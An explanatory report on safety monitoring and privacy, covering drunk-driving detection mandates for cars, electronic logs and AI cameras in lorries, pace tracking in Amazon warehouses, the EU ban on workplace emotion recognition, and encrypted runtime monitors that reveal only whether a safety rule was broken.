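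The potential benefit is large. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver was over the usual legal alcohol limit. *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That is about 80% of those deaths, so the estimate assumes that almost every car on the road has the technology and that it works nearly every time.

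NHTSA says no such technology is ready. It knows of no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It warns that Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, so even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes.

NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of drunk driving in 2020. If each was one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves a drunk driver. A system that correctly classified 99.9% of both drunk and sober drivers would stop almost all of the 127 million drunk trips, but also about 227 million sober ones, nearly one a year for each licensed driver in the country. Only 36% of the drivers it stopped would be drunk. To stop ten drunk drivers for every sober one, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.006%.

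A mistake here is also much more serious than an unnecessary beep. A sober person might be unable to drive to hospital or get away from someone violent. NHTSA warns that if the system detects impairment while the car is moving, stopping it in its lane could be dangerous.

Some mistakes would be easier to accept if the car's response were milder. Euro NCAP (2024), the European programme that rates new cars for safety, describes a "high sensitivity mode" in a draft test protocol. When the car classifies the driver as impaired, its safety systems warn or intervene earlier than usual. A sober driver misclassified as impaired would find this irritating but could still get home. But the American law requires technology that can prevent or limit driving.

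The kind of sensor also affects privacy. A sensor that measures alcohol in the air near the driver, or through the skin when the driver touches a button, reveals little else. A camera has to infer drunkenness from the eyes and face, so it is likely to be more intrusive, but it is also likely to be cheaper because many cars already have one. MADD estimates that adding the function to an existing camera could cost as little as a few dollars per car, compared with $150 to $200 at first for the breath sensor.

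MADD rejects any technology that gives the government or the police access to information, and points out that the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store or sell driver data, though that doesn't necessarily mean the law forbids storing it. The European rule expressly requires deletion, while NHTSA still lists privacy among the issues it must resolve. A review of surveys by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a US research group, found that many drivers value safety technology but worry about systems that collect information on how people behave in the car.

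The law does not require a switch that the authorities can operate remotely, although opponents call the technology a "kill switch". Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects the claim, common on social media, that new cars will have one in 2027. The opponents' concern that cars might not start for sober people is better founded, and NHTSA's figures support it.

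Congress has repeatedly debated whether to keep the mandate. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block the mandate's funding, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reports that 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in opposing the amendment. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) and *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri* (Burlison, 2026) then proposed repealing the mandate.

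In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would deny money for writing the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported. Under the amendment, the transport secretary "may study" the technology instead, according to MADD (2026). The committee's vote did not change the law. In late October, Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026) noted that NHTSA had still not issued any regulations.

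## Electronic logs and cameras in lorries

Since December 2017, most long-distance lorries in the United States have had to carry an electronic logging device, a requirement meant to reduce tired driving. The device records when the lorry is moving, so that inspectors can check how long the driver has been at the wheel. Many large haulage companies already had the devices and most small ones did not, so researchers could compare companies that had to install them with companies that the rule hardly affected.

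### Tiredness and the legal working day

IIHS's *Large trucks* calls the share of lorry crashes caused by tiredness uncertain. A federal study of 967 crashes, published in 2006, found that 13% of the large lorries involved had fatigued drivers, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate of up to 20%.

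The US rules address these crashes indirectly, by limiting working time rather than monitoring whether the driver is alert. After ten consecutive hours off duty, a driver may drive for up to 11 hours, but only within 14 hours of starting work. Time spent waiting and loading counts towards the 14 hours but not the 11. Weekly limits also apply. A driver can obey all of these rules and still be exhausted after a noisy night at a truck stop.

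Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. Levinson, in *‘Data Driven’ Review*, notes that truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded limits on those hours since the 1930s whenever the limits got in the way of making money.

### What the device records, and the court challenge

The logging device connects to the engine and collects little data. It records the date, time, location, engine hours and mileage, and identifies the driver, the vehicle and the company. It does this only at set moments, such as when the engine starts, when the driver's duty status changes and once an hour on the road. It records the location only to within about a mile. The driver enters everything else by hand, because the device cannot detect whether the driver of a parked lorry is asleep or unloading it.

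In 2010, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates lorry safety, issued a rule that would have required recorders only at companies with serious violations. A federal appeals court struck it down because the agency had not dealt with the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers. In 2012, Congress ordered the agency to require devices in most lorries, whatever the company's record. The resulting rule affected an estimated 3.5 million drivers.

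The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association and two truckers asked the same court to strike down the new rule, arguing that the device was not automatic enough and that it violated drivers' privacy. Judge Hamilton (2016) rejected both arguments in *Owner-Operator Independent Dri v. TRAN*, writing that a device that needed no input from the driver would require constant video or sensors on the body, which would be "breathtakingly invasive".

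The drivers also relied on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court did not decide whether the mandate amounted to a search, because it found that any such search would be reasonable. Lorry driving is dangerous and heavily regulated, inspectors had read paper logs without a warrant for generations, and they may use the electronic ones only to enforce the hours rules. The court also counted the device's limited data in the rule's favour. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2017 (Holland & Knight, 2017).

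The rule protects drivers from their employers less thoroughly. It bans harassment, but defines it as using the device's data to make someone drive while impaired or beyond the legal hours. Drivers feared that dispatchers would use the device to wake them, so it must have a mute button or volume control. It must also keep the original record when someone edits a log. But employers store the data, and the rule requires only that they protect drivers' privacy in a way "consistent with sound business practices."

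### What happened to violations and crashes

Before electronic logs became mandatory, the government predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* summarises a published study in which Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested this prediction. They used data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Unlike most studies of bedroom cameras on psychiatric wards, theirs had a comparison group, made up of eight of the large companies that had installed the devices years earlier.

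The mandate clearly improved compliance with the hours rules. Afterwards, companies with a single lorry had 43% fewer hours violations, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes frequently. Their crashes did not fall and may have risen.

The three researchers gave the unadjusted figures from an earlier version of the study in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (MH&L News). The article's table compares weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and 2018.

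| Size of company | Unsafe driving violations | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| One lorry | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six lorries | +18.6% | Roughly the same rise |
| Large companies | +6.5% | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

Compliance improved further when inspectors enforced the rule more strictly. Independent drivers had an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% during the first months of light enforcement and 6.0% once penalties increased in April 2018.

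The evidence that crashes rose is weaker than the evidence that they did not fall. More freight could have put more small lorries on the road in 2018. Scott, Balthrop and Miller adjusted for this using an index of total freight shipments and the number of registered companies, but neither measures how many miles each small company drove. If those companies drove about 12% more miles, their crash rate per mile did not rise.

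### Why drivers might hurry

Most long-distance drivers are paid by the mile or by the load, and few are paid for time spent waiting at a warehouse. Suppose a driver starts at 6 a.m. with 600 miles to cover and must stop driving by 8 p.m. In 11 hours of driving, the driver can cover that distance at an average of 55 mph. If the warehouse holds the lorry for four hours and the driver then takes the compulsory half-hour break, only 9.5 hours remain, and the driver must average 63 mph. At 55 mph, the driver would finish about 80 miles short and, at 60 cents a mile, lose nearly $50. On a paper log, the driver could have recorded a later start and kept driving past 8 p.m.

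Schedules this tight existed long before the mandate. The National Academies cite estimates from 1995 and 2003 that 33% to 43% of long-distance drivers carrying produce or chilled goods out of Florida would have had to speed to arrive on time while obeying the hours rules.

By a rough calculation, hurrying could cancel the benefit. Fatigue was involved in 13% of crashes. If those crashes fell by 43%, as hours violations did, total crashes would fall by 5.6%. The 2006 crash study also found that 22.9% of the lorries had been going too fast for the conditions. If those crashes rose by 26%, as unsafe driving violations did, the total would rise by 6%. Crashes may not change in step with violations, however, and some involve both fatigue and speed.

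The device may also miss some of the most tiring work. In a study that filmed drivers on the job, their risk of a crash, near miss or similar event hardly changed between the 8th and 11th hours of driving. But the risk rose with total hours worked when they had combined driving with several hours of other work. Drivers enter that other work by hand, and they have a reason to record it as rest because that leaves them more hours under the weekly limit.

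Heavy Duty Trucking reported another explanation from the working paper. Before the mandate, drivers who were over their legal hours had a reason to drive carefully, because being stopped could expose the violation, and the mandate removed that reason.

If the problem is that drivers are in a hurry, raising their pay or paying them for waiting time might help more than a better log. BGSU's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* describes a study of more than 40,000 companies in which higher pay was associated with fewer crashes, though the link weakened when jobs were scarce or companies' costs rose. The National Academies found no persuasive evidence that pay itself was the cause, because higher wages may simply attract safer drivers.

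### Conflicting evidence on the logs

The main evidence for electronic logs is a study that Virginia Tech carried out with FMCSA funding before the mandate. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) covers 11 companies, 82,943 crashes and 15.6 billion miles. Lorries with recorders had 11.7% fewer crashes per mile than lorries without them, and 53% fewer violations of the driving limits. The data contained too few fatigue-related crashes to show whether those were also less frequent. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, the drivers' association emphasised this gap because the devices were supposed to prevent such crashes.

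Crashes overall were 11.7% less frequent in lorries with recorders, but crashes that the driver could have prevented were only 5.1% less frequent, so the difference in other crashes must have been more than 11.7%. A log that keeps drivers rested should mostly reduce the crashes they can prevent. The larger difference in other crashes suggests that the lorries with recorders also had safer routes or some other advantage. The sample consisted mainly of large companies that had chosen the technology, so the results cannot be used to predict how self-employed drivers would react to being forced to use it.

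An analyst named Bryan disputed the finding on speeding in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*. He reported that speeding violations fell steeply across the industry between the eight months before April 2018 and the eight months after. He thinks drivers slowed down because companies often bought speed tracking along with the logs. Speeding could have fallen across the industry as a whole even if independent drivers, who have no manager watching their speed, drove faster. His "before" period also includes more than three months in which the mandate already applied.

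National death totals cannot show whether the electronic log mandate has saved lives. Deaths in crashes involving large lorries rose in 2018, and some critics blamed the mandate, but Overdrive's *ELDs innocent until proven guilty as highway killers* points out that deaths had risen much faster in 2017. The forecast saving of 26 lives is less than 1% of the roughly 3,300 people a year who died in lorries with trailers or in the vehicles they hit. Chance alone can easily change a total that size by 50. Five years after enforcement began, FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* found that the government could not confirm any improvement in safety.

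Even the records have turned out to be less reliable than regulators assumed. In November 2026, FMCSA took 133 devices off its approved list (Lockridge, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, 2026). Some providers had allegedly let companies phone a support line to erase driving time. Others had produced logs showing lorries travelling at up to 130 mph, which made the driving time look shorter. At least one device was soon back on the list (FleetOwner, *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list*, 2026).

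Manufacturers certify their own electronic logging devices, but the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent certification (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). Inspectors can count only the violations they find, so some of the apparent rise in compliance could be due to better-hidden cheating.

### Cameras that save a few seconds

Many haulage companies also choose to fit cab cameras, which film the driver and the road. An event-triggered camera records continuously, overwriting old footage, and saves a clip only when a sensor detects hard braking, a swerve or an impact. A typical clip covers eight seconds before the event and four seconds after it, so twenty clips a month would come to four minutes of video. Staff review the clips, and a manager goes through the worrying ones with the driver.

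Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech tested this method at two haulage companies in a 2011 study funded by FMCSA. For the first four weeks, the cameras recorded but managers could not see the clips. For the next 13 weeks, managers saw the clips and coached the drivers, and a light on the device showed drivers when they had triggered it. Risky events per mile fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. The study had no separate group of drivers without coaching, so changes in season or routes could have caused part of the fall.

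A later trial, published in 2017, did have a control group. Jennifer Bell and colleagues at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a US government research body, fitted cameras to 315 vehicles at two companies and collected data for about two years. When drivers received both warning lights and coaching, their odds of risky driving fell 48% further than the control group's. With the lights alone, the odds fell 14% further, but the margin of error ranged from a 49% fall to a 43% rise.

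These trials are useful for judging privacy because the cameras also recorded drivers who received no coaching. Filming alone therefore cannot explain the coached drivers' extra improvement.

But both trials counted risky driving, not injuries or deaths. If researchers had judged the electronic logs only by violations of driving-hours rules, the logs would have seemed successful too. In 2017, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, estimated that video monitoring could prevent up to 293 deaths a year in crashes involving large lorries. That estimate needs to be tested in the same way as the government's forecast for the logs, which failed the test.

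### AI in the cab

Newer cameras use AI to check continuously for phone use, drowsiness and close following, instead of being triggered by a jolt. They can warn a driver before anything goes wrong, but they also let an employer count many more kinds of event.

Most of the published figures come from companies with a stake in the results. Amazon said that accidents fell by 48% when it piloted AI cameras in delivery vans in 2020, but it published no comparison group. In 2023, Virginia Tech tested three brands of camera for Motive, which makes one of them. Motive's camera warned drivers about 86% of unsafe acts, Lytx's about 32% and Samsara's about 21%. Samsara disputed the test, which measured only detection rates, not accidents.

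False alarms can cost drivers money. In 2021, the news site Motherboard reported that Amazon's cameras marked delivery drivers down when another car cut in front of them, and that low scores could cost them bonuses. In a survey published in 2023 by the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research body, drivers who had cameras facing them gave the cameras an average approval score of 2.24 out of 10. Long-distance drivers also sleep in their cabs, so a camera that stays on after work can film them sleeping.

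### What employers do with the data

Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, spent years interviewing truckers and the people who manage and inspect them for her book *Data Driven*. Many drivers felt insulted by the logging device. She describes the message they heard as "We don't trust you to tell the truth" (Truckers News, *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*). Many drivers also told her that the industry's real problems were low pay and long waits at warehouses, which the device does nothing to fix.

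The mandate also made it easier for employers to collect more than the law requires. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares it to a law requiring everyone to carry a phone. The law might require only that the phone can make calls, but almost every phone on sale also has a camera and tracks its owner's location. Similarly, companies that had to buy a logging device could get one that also tracked speed, braking and live location. This is another example of the bundling problem. The rule's one-mile limit on location precision does not stop an employer from buying a more precise tracker.

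Levy found that this secondary use shifted power from drivers to dispatchers. Previously, only the driver could know whether the road was icy or he was too tired to go on. With live data, a dispatcher could dispute his account. Some companies also pressured drivers by sharing their performance data with their colleagues and families. A device meant to prevent tired driving can encourage it if a dispatcher uses the log to point out that a tired driver can legally drive for two more hours.

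Coaching also depends on trust between driver and manager. A driver may accept advice about a near miss from a manager he trusts, but dispute every clip if the manager uses the footage to cut his pay.

The evidence on logs and cameras suggests that what a company measures, and what managers do with the result, can matter more than how much data it collects. The logging device collects little data. It measures drivers' hours, which are only loosely related to crashes, and drivers still have the same reasons to hurry. The cameras are more intrusive, but they record dangerous driving directly, and in the better trial they clearly helped only when someone discussed the clips with the driver. That trial did not show that coaching needs video. A company could coach drivers using only their speed and braking data, and a trial comparing this with video coaching would show whether filming is necessary.

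## Tracking the pace of warehouse work

Someone who picks goods from warehouse shelves may bend, reach and lift thousands of times in a shift. Repeated strain can gradually injure the back and shoulders, and forklift trucks can cause sudden, serious injuries. Sensors can warn workers of both dangers, but employers can also use them to measure how fast each person works. This may lead workers to hurry, as electronic logs may have led some lorry drivers to speed, and workers who hurry may get hurt more often.

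Hazard monitoring checks for dangerous conditions, such as heat, awkward lifting or an approaching vehicle. Productivity monitoring measures how much each worker does. A forklift, like a factory robot, has to detect that a person is close in order to stop in time, but it doesn't have to identify them. A manager who wants to rank staff by speed needs a record for each named worker.

### What the sensors record

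In Amazon's French warehouses, employees use a handheld scanner as they store, pick and pack items. According to *Employee monitoring* (2024), a statement by France's data protection regulator, CNIL, Amazon stored data from every scan and used it to calculate each person's productivity, quality of work and periods of inactivity. Supervisors could see the time of each scan, the number of items in the last hour and the worker's latest error, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Amazon used the scanners to monitor 43 indicators for quality alone.

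Other sensors were designed for safety. *Smart digital monitoring systems for occupational safety and health* (Andriescu, Battaglini and colleagues, 2022), a summary for the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes wearables that warn people about bad posture and systems that stop speeding vehicles. The last column of the table lists things an employer could do with the same data, though not every employer does them.

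| Sensor | Use against a hazard | Use to track pace |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld scanner | Move someone to lighter work after a set number of lifts | Count items per hour and time pauses |
| Motion sensor on the body | Vibrate when the wearer bends dangerously | Count lifts and detect rests |
| Radio tags on workers and vehicles | Slow a forklift near a person | Time how long someone spends at each shelf |
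| Camera with AI | Detect a spill or missing safety equipment | Time each task |
| Heart-rate or temperature sensor | Tell the wearer to take a break from the heat | Compare how hard people are working |

Most hazard monitoring can work without a lasting record of named individuals. A motion sensor can vibrate to warn a worker without informing a manager. Andriescu and colleagues also describe systems that give safety managers combined data on workers' movements to help them change the layout of a production line. If most people in one aisle bend too far, the manager can raise the shelf without knowing their names.

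The risk from heat is harder to monitor without personal data. A wall thermometer collects no data about anyone, but some people cope with heat much worse than others. A body sensor could protect them and send its warning only to the wearer.

### Counting studies for and against

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 122 studies and interviewed people from 11 organisations for *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025. Thirty-six of the studies dealt with physical health and safety, and 38 with mental health. The table shows how many studies supported each finding.

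| Effect of monitoring | Studies | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts workers to health and safety problems | 13 | 10 |
| Reduces the risk of injury | 13 | 8 |
| Increases the risk of injury | 4 | 7 |
| Adds to fatigue or physical ailments | 3 | 3 |
| Makes workers feel safer | 2 | 3 |
| Harms mental health when it is continuous | 8 | 6 |
| Harms mental health when employers are not open about it | 6 | 7 |

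On injuries, the studies appear to favour monitoring by 13 to 4, but this count gives weak and strong studies the same weight. Seven of the 13 also appear among the 13 studies on alerts, so the two groups contain only 19 different studies. Two studies are counted on both sides of the injury question. The favourable studies include work on an antenna for radio tags, several attempts to detect fatigue in construction workers and a pilot study of ballet dancers. Such research can show that a sensor works, but not that injuries fall after an employer buys it.

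Eight of the organisations said that monitoring can reduce injuries when employers use it for safety, and seven said it can increase them when employers use it to measure productivity. Both views could be right, since they concern different uses of monitoring. GAO acknowledges that few of the studies used clinical measures, and that some relied on workers' self-reports or did not follow people over time.

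### A survey of monitored workers

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, surveyed 1,273 US workers in July 2024 for Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024). The survey covered all kinds of jobs and asked people how often their employer tracked their productivity electronically, how fast they had to work and whether they had been injured at work in the past year.

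| | Productivity tracked all the time | Never tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Work faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
| Feel anxious at work | 53% | 41% |
| Injured in the past year | about 9% | about 4% |
| Injured in the past year, after adjustment | 9.6% | 5.2% |

The adjustment accounts for differences between the two groups of workers and their workplaces, such as industry and employer size. If monitoring caused the whole remaining gap of 4.4 percentage points, about one extra person would be injured each year for every 23 constantly tracked workers.

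But the estimate is based on few injuries. About 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, reported one. If 250 respondents were tracked all the time and 600 were never tracked (these group sizes are invented), the true gap could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to more than eight percentage points.

A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty but could not establish whether monitoring causes injuries. Employers may monitor the most physically demanding jobs most closely, and a broad category such as "warehousing" includes both people who lift boxes and people who answer the phone. A company might also install monitoring because many of its workers were getting hurt. The same person reports both the monitoring and the injury, and someone who is angry with an employer may notice or remember more of each. Hertel-Fernandez says the survey cannot settle the question.

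The survey also asked people what they thought the monitoring was for. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between monitoring and injuries or an unsafe pace among people who believed it protected their health and safety. The link was much stronger among those who believed it was for discipline. Of those who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring to discipline workers, 57% said they worked too fast, compared with 14% of those who strongly disagreed.

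This pattern supports the distinction between hazard and productivity monitoring, but it has another explanation. People who have never been hurt and trust their managers may be more likely to believe that a camera is there to protect them.

### Pace and injuries at Amazon

A Washington Post investigation found that injury rates at Amazon's warehouses were substantially higher than at other warehouse companies, according to Equitable Growth. In a separate survey of nearly 1,500 Amazon warehouse workers at more than 400 sites, workers reported high rates of injury and said they had to work faster than was healthy or safe. Neither finding isolates the effect of pace, because warehouses also differ in what people lift, how long they work and how fully managers record injuries.

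In December 2024, staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders published a report based partly on internal Amazon documents. Project Soteria, an Amazon study, had found a link between speed and injuries and recommended easing discipline for slow workers. Amazon did not adopt the recommendation. The company replied that a second internal team had checked the study and found its conclusions invalid, and that the Senate report relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes.

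Regulators have had mixed success acting on such findings. Washington state's labour agency concluded that Amazon's practices, including productivity tracking, forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company. California law requires large warehouses to tell workers about any quotas and forbids quotas that interfere with breaks or safety rules (California Labor Lab, *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health*, 2026). In 2024, the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas.

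Amazon could test the effect of pace much better than outsiders can, because it has both scan times and injury records for a very large workforce. It could choose warehouses at random, stop disciplining slow workers there, and compare injuries with those at its other sites. Researchers could also use the California law, which does not cover small employers, such as centres with fewer than 100 workers. Comparing injuries at independent centres just above and just below that size might show whether limits on quotas reduce them.

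### The French fine and the appeal

In December 2023, CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. It objected to three of the indicators calculated from scanner data and to how long Amazon kept the data. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In December 2025, the court overturned the findings on the indicators, upheld the finding on data storage, and cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on national court rulings.

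| Practice | What it involved | CNIL | Conseil d'État |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | Flagging an item that a worker stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time" | Flagging a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency" | Recording interruptions of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Storage | Keeping all the indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

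CNIL argued that the indicators could force employees to justify every interruption, however short. The court considered them less intrusive, noting that idle time was recorded only after ten minutes and that latency was measured only immediately before and after scheduled breaks, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

An Amazon spokesperson defended the company's systems as "necessary for ensuring the safety, quality, and efficiency of operations", Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024) reports. CNIL accepted that quality and safety could justify precise monitoring, but said Amazon could achieve both with other data it already had in real time.

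None of the three indicators measures a physical hazard. A scanner that is inactive for ten minutes might mean its user has collapsed, but a fall sensor would raise the alarm much sooner. Amazon's stated reason for measuring idle time was to investigate supply chain problems quickly, according to SecurityWeek. After the fine, it said it would extend the idle-time warning from 10 to 30 minutes, which makes it hard to argue that the shorter limit was essential for safety.

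The "stow machine gun" indicator is unusual because it flags people for working too fast. Amazon used it to find storage errors, but an employer could use a similar signal to slow people down before they strain themselves. Amazon said it would stop using the indicator to flag handling speeds.

The dispute over storage shows that the company could have kept much less data. Someone who scans an item every 12 seconds for seven hours a day makes about 46,000 scans in 22 shifts. CNIL said that real-time data and weekly totals for each employee would be enough to assign work, assess people and identify who needed training. Amazon did not convince the court that it needed every indicator for 31 days. Strain injuries can take longer than a month to develop, so a safety researcher might want older data, but could use records that link the pace of each job to later injuries without naming workers.

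### Stress, performance and broken rules

Pace tracking would be easier to justify if it clearly made people work better. A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, which combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but did find that it increases stress. People had better attitudes to monitoring when employers were open about it and intruded less.

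Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar found similar results in another meta-analysis the same year, using 70 samples. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation with stress (0.11). If half of a workforce were monitored, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored half had above-average stress, compared with 46% of the others.

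California Labor Lab cites a survey with a larger gap, in which 56% of monitored workers and 40% of other workers felt stressed at work. As with the injury survey, the gap may arise because stressful jobs attract more monitoring. The meta-analyses combine many kinds of work and monitoring, including laboratory tasks, so their averages may understate the stress in a warehouse where people fear losing their jobs for being slow.

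Monitoring can also make people less willing to follow rules. Siegel, König and Lazar found a small positive correlation (0.09) between monitoring and behaviour that harms the employer. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions and work slowly on purpose. They then gave 200 people a set of tasks and told half that they were being monitored. That half cheated more. The researchers think this happened because people who feel watched take less responsibility for their own conduct. The effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly.

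These experiments did not measure breaches of safety rules. If the effect extends to such breaches, tracking every pause in a warehouse might make workers less careful about lifting properly when they are not monitored by a sensor.

### The case for more data

*How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience*, from the US technology think tank ITIF, argues that the greater danger is that fear of surveillance will keep useful sensors out of workplaces. On this view, workers are being injured because their employers collect too little data. US regulators recorded 18,312 severe injuries involving machinery between 2015 and 2023, about 21% of all the severe injuries they tracked. A sensor can warn a particular worker whose sleeve is about to catch in a machine, while a training course gives everyone the same advice. Only about 4% of US companies had adopted advanced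 workplace technologies by 2021.

ITIF also points out that managers have always watched employees, and that consistent records may be fairer than a manager's impressions. It wants lawmakers to regulate how employers use data instead of banning types of sensor, because a law that treats every sensor as surveillance could block a forklift alarm along with a keystroke logger.

The argument for monitoring is strongest for immediate physical dangers. A forklift that stops automatically when it gets near a person prevents injuries with very little personal data, so banning it for the sake of privacy would do little to protect anyone.

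ITIF's evidence is weaker for long-term injuries and fatigue. The evidence for one of its examples, Amazon's ErgoPick software for reducing strain during picking, comes from Amazon's own case study. In another example, grocery workers wearing back-support suits reported 30% less back pain and completed 8% more work per shift. These suits don't have to record anything, so the result doesn't support collecting data. The extra work could also cancel some of the benefit if the employer made the higher output the new target.

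ITIF says that severe injuries have declined slightly overall, while the share involving machinery has stayed stubbornly constant. If so, severe injuries from machinery must have declined too.

Few studies measure injuries, perhaps partly because the sensors are not widely used, so the lack of evidence does not prove that they fail. Andriescu and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the technology, say that good data on its effectiveness are hard to get. ITIF concedes that false alarms and unreliable data remain widespread, and that employers can use efficiency gains to demand an unreasonable pace. Its proposal to regulate use depends on someone detecting misuse, which is difficult once an employer holds a detailed record of each worker.

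### Removing the hazard first

Andriescu and colleagues advise employers to treat monitoring as one part of a safety programme. They refer to the hierarchy of controls, a standard ranking of safety measures that puts removing a hazard first, followed by replacing it with something safer, engineering changes, changes to how people work, and finally protective equipment. If a low shelf makes people bend, raising it protects everyone and collects no data. A vest that vibrates when someone bends leaves the shelf low and makes the worker responsible for avoiding injury.

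They also recommend that employers decide at the start who owns the data, who can see it and what it is for, and that they involve workers in designing the system. The US survey offers some support for this. In workplaces with a union, 65% of workers said their employer used monitoring to protect health and safety, compared with 37% in workplaces without one, although unionised workers were also more likely to be monitored.

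Workplace sensors, like fall detectors, can perform worse in use than in the laboratory. Andriescu and colleagues warn that an inaccurate sensor could let workers exceed safe exposure limits. In the United States, the Department of Labor published advice on human oversight and openness in monitoring in October 2024, but had removed it from its website by January 2025, according to GAO.

### The ban on reading emotions at work

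Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or heartbeat. The ban exempts systems used for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Concern about accuracy is one reason for the ban. A researcher told GAO that emotion-monitoring software may wrongly attribute negative emotions to workers of some races more often than to workers of other races, and an employer could discipline them because of that error.

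The Act does not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions, and its preamble mentions systems that detect tired pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The ban therefore does not cover a camera that warns a forklift driver who is nodding off, but it does cover software that scores whether a picker looks bored or angry, unless the employer can show a genuine medical or safety purpose.

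The European Commission interprets the safety exception narrowly in its guidelines, published in February 2025. The exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud, and it does not allow employers to monitor stress or burnout in general. That rules out some of the uses ITIF hopes for, such as wearables that detect signs of stress and report them to the employer.

Heart-rate sensors are difficult to classify because heat, effort and anger can all raise the pulse. Their legal classification therefore has to depend on what the software infers, which an update could change without any change to the sensor.

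## Encrypted monitors that learn only whether a rule was broken

Cryptography can ease the recursive oversight problem, in which an inspector who sees people's data could misuse it too. It lets an outside inspector check the data against a safety rule and learn only whether someone broke the rule. It protects people from the inspector, but not from the organisation that owns the sensors.

An organisation could also run the check itself and publish the result, but Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini argue in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025) that the public would have little reason to trust hospitals that certified themselves. In their design, an outside inspector operates a runtime monitor, a program that checks a system's outputs against a formal rule, called a specification, while the system runs.

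### A rule about who is in the building

One test case is an office building with two types of staff, A and B. There must always be at least as many type A staff inside as type B. For example, type A might be people trained to lead an evacuation, and type B contractors who don't know the exits.

At each door, the access system counts how many people of each type have entered and left since the last check. Each check is called a round, and rounds might come a second apart for a metro system or a day apart for a bank.

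The latest arrivals and departures do not show how many people are inside, so the monitor has to carry information from one round to the next. This information is its state, which here consists of two numbers, the A count and the B count. If σ is the new data from the doors and μ is the current state, two functions define the rule:

new state = nextstate(σ, μ)

flag = flag(σ, μ)

The next-state function adds the arrivals to each count and subtracts the departures. The flag is 1 if this leaves fewer type A staff than type B staff inside, and 0 otherwise.

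| Round | Type A movements | Type B movements | A inside | B inside | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 enter | 2 enter | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 enter | 3 enter | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 leave | None | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Anyone who sees the whole table knows when staff come and go. Under the protocol, the building's owner sends the inspector one message per round, and the inspector can recover only the flag, a single bit, from it. The inspector's computer stores the counts in scrambled form between rounds, but the inspector cannot read them.

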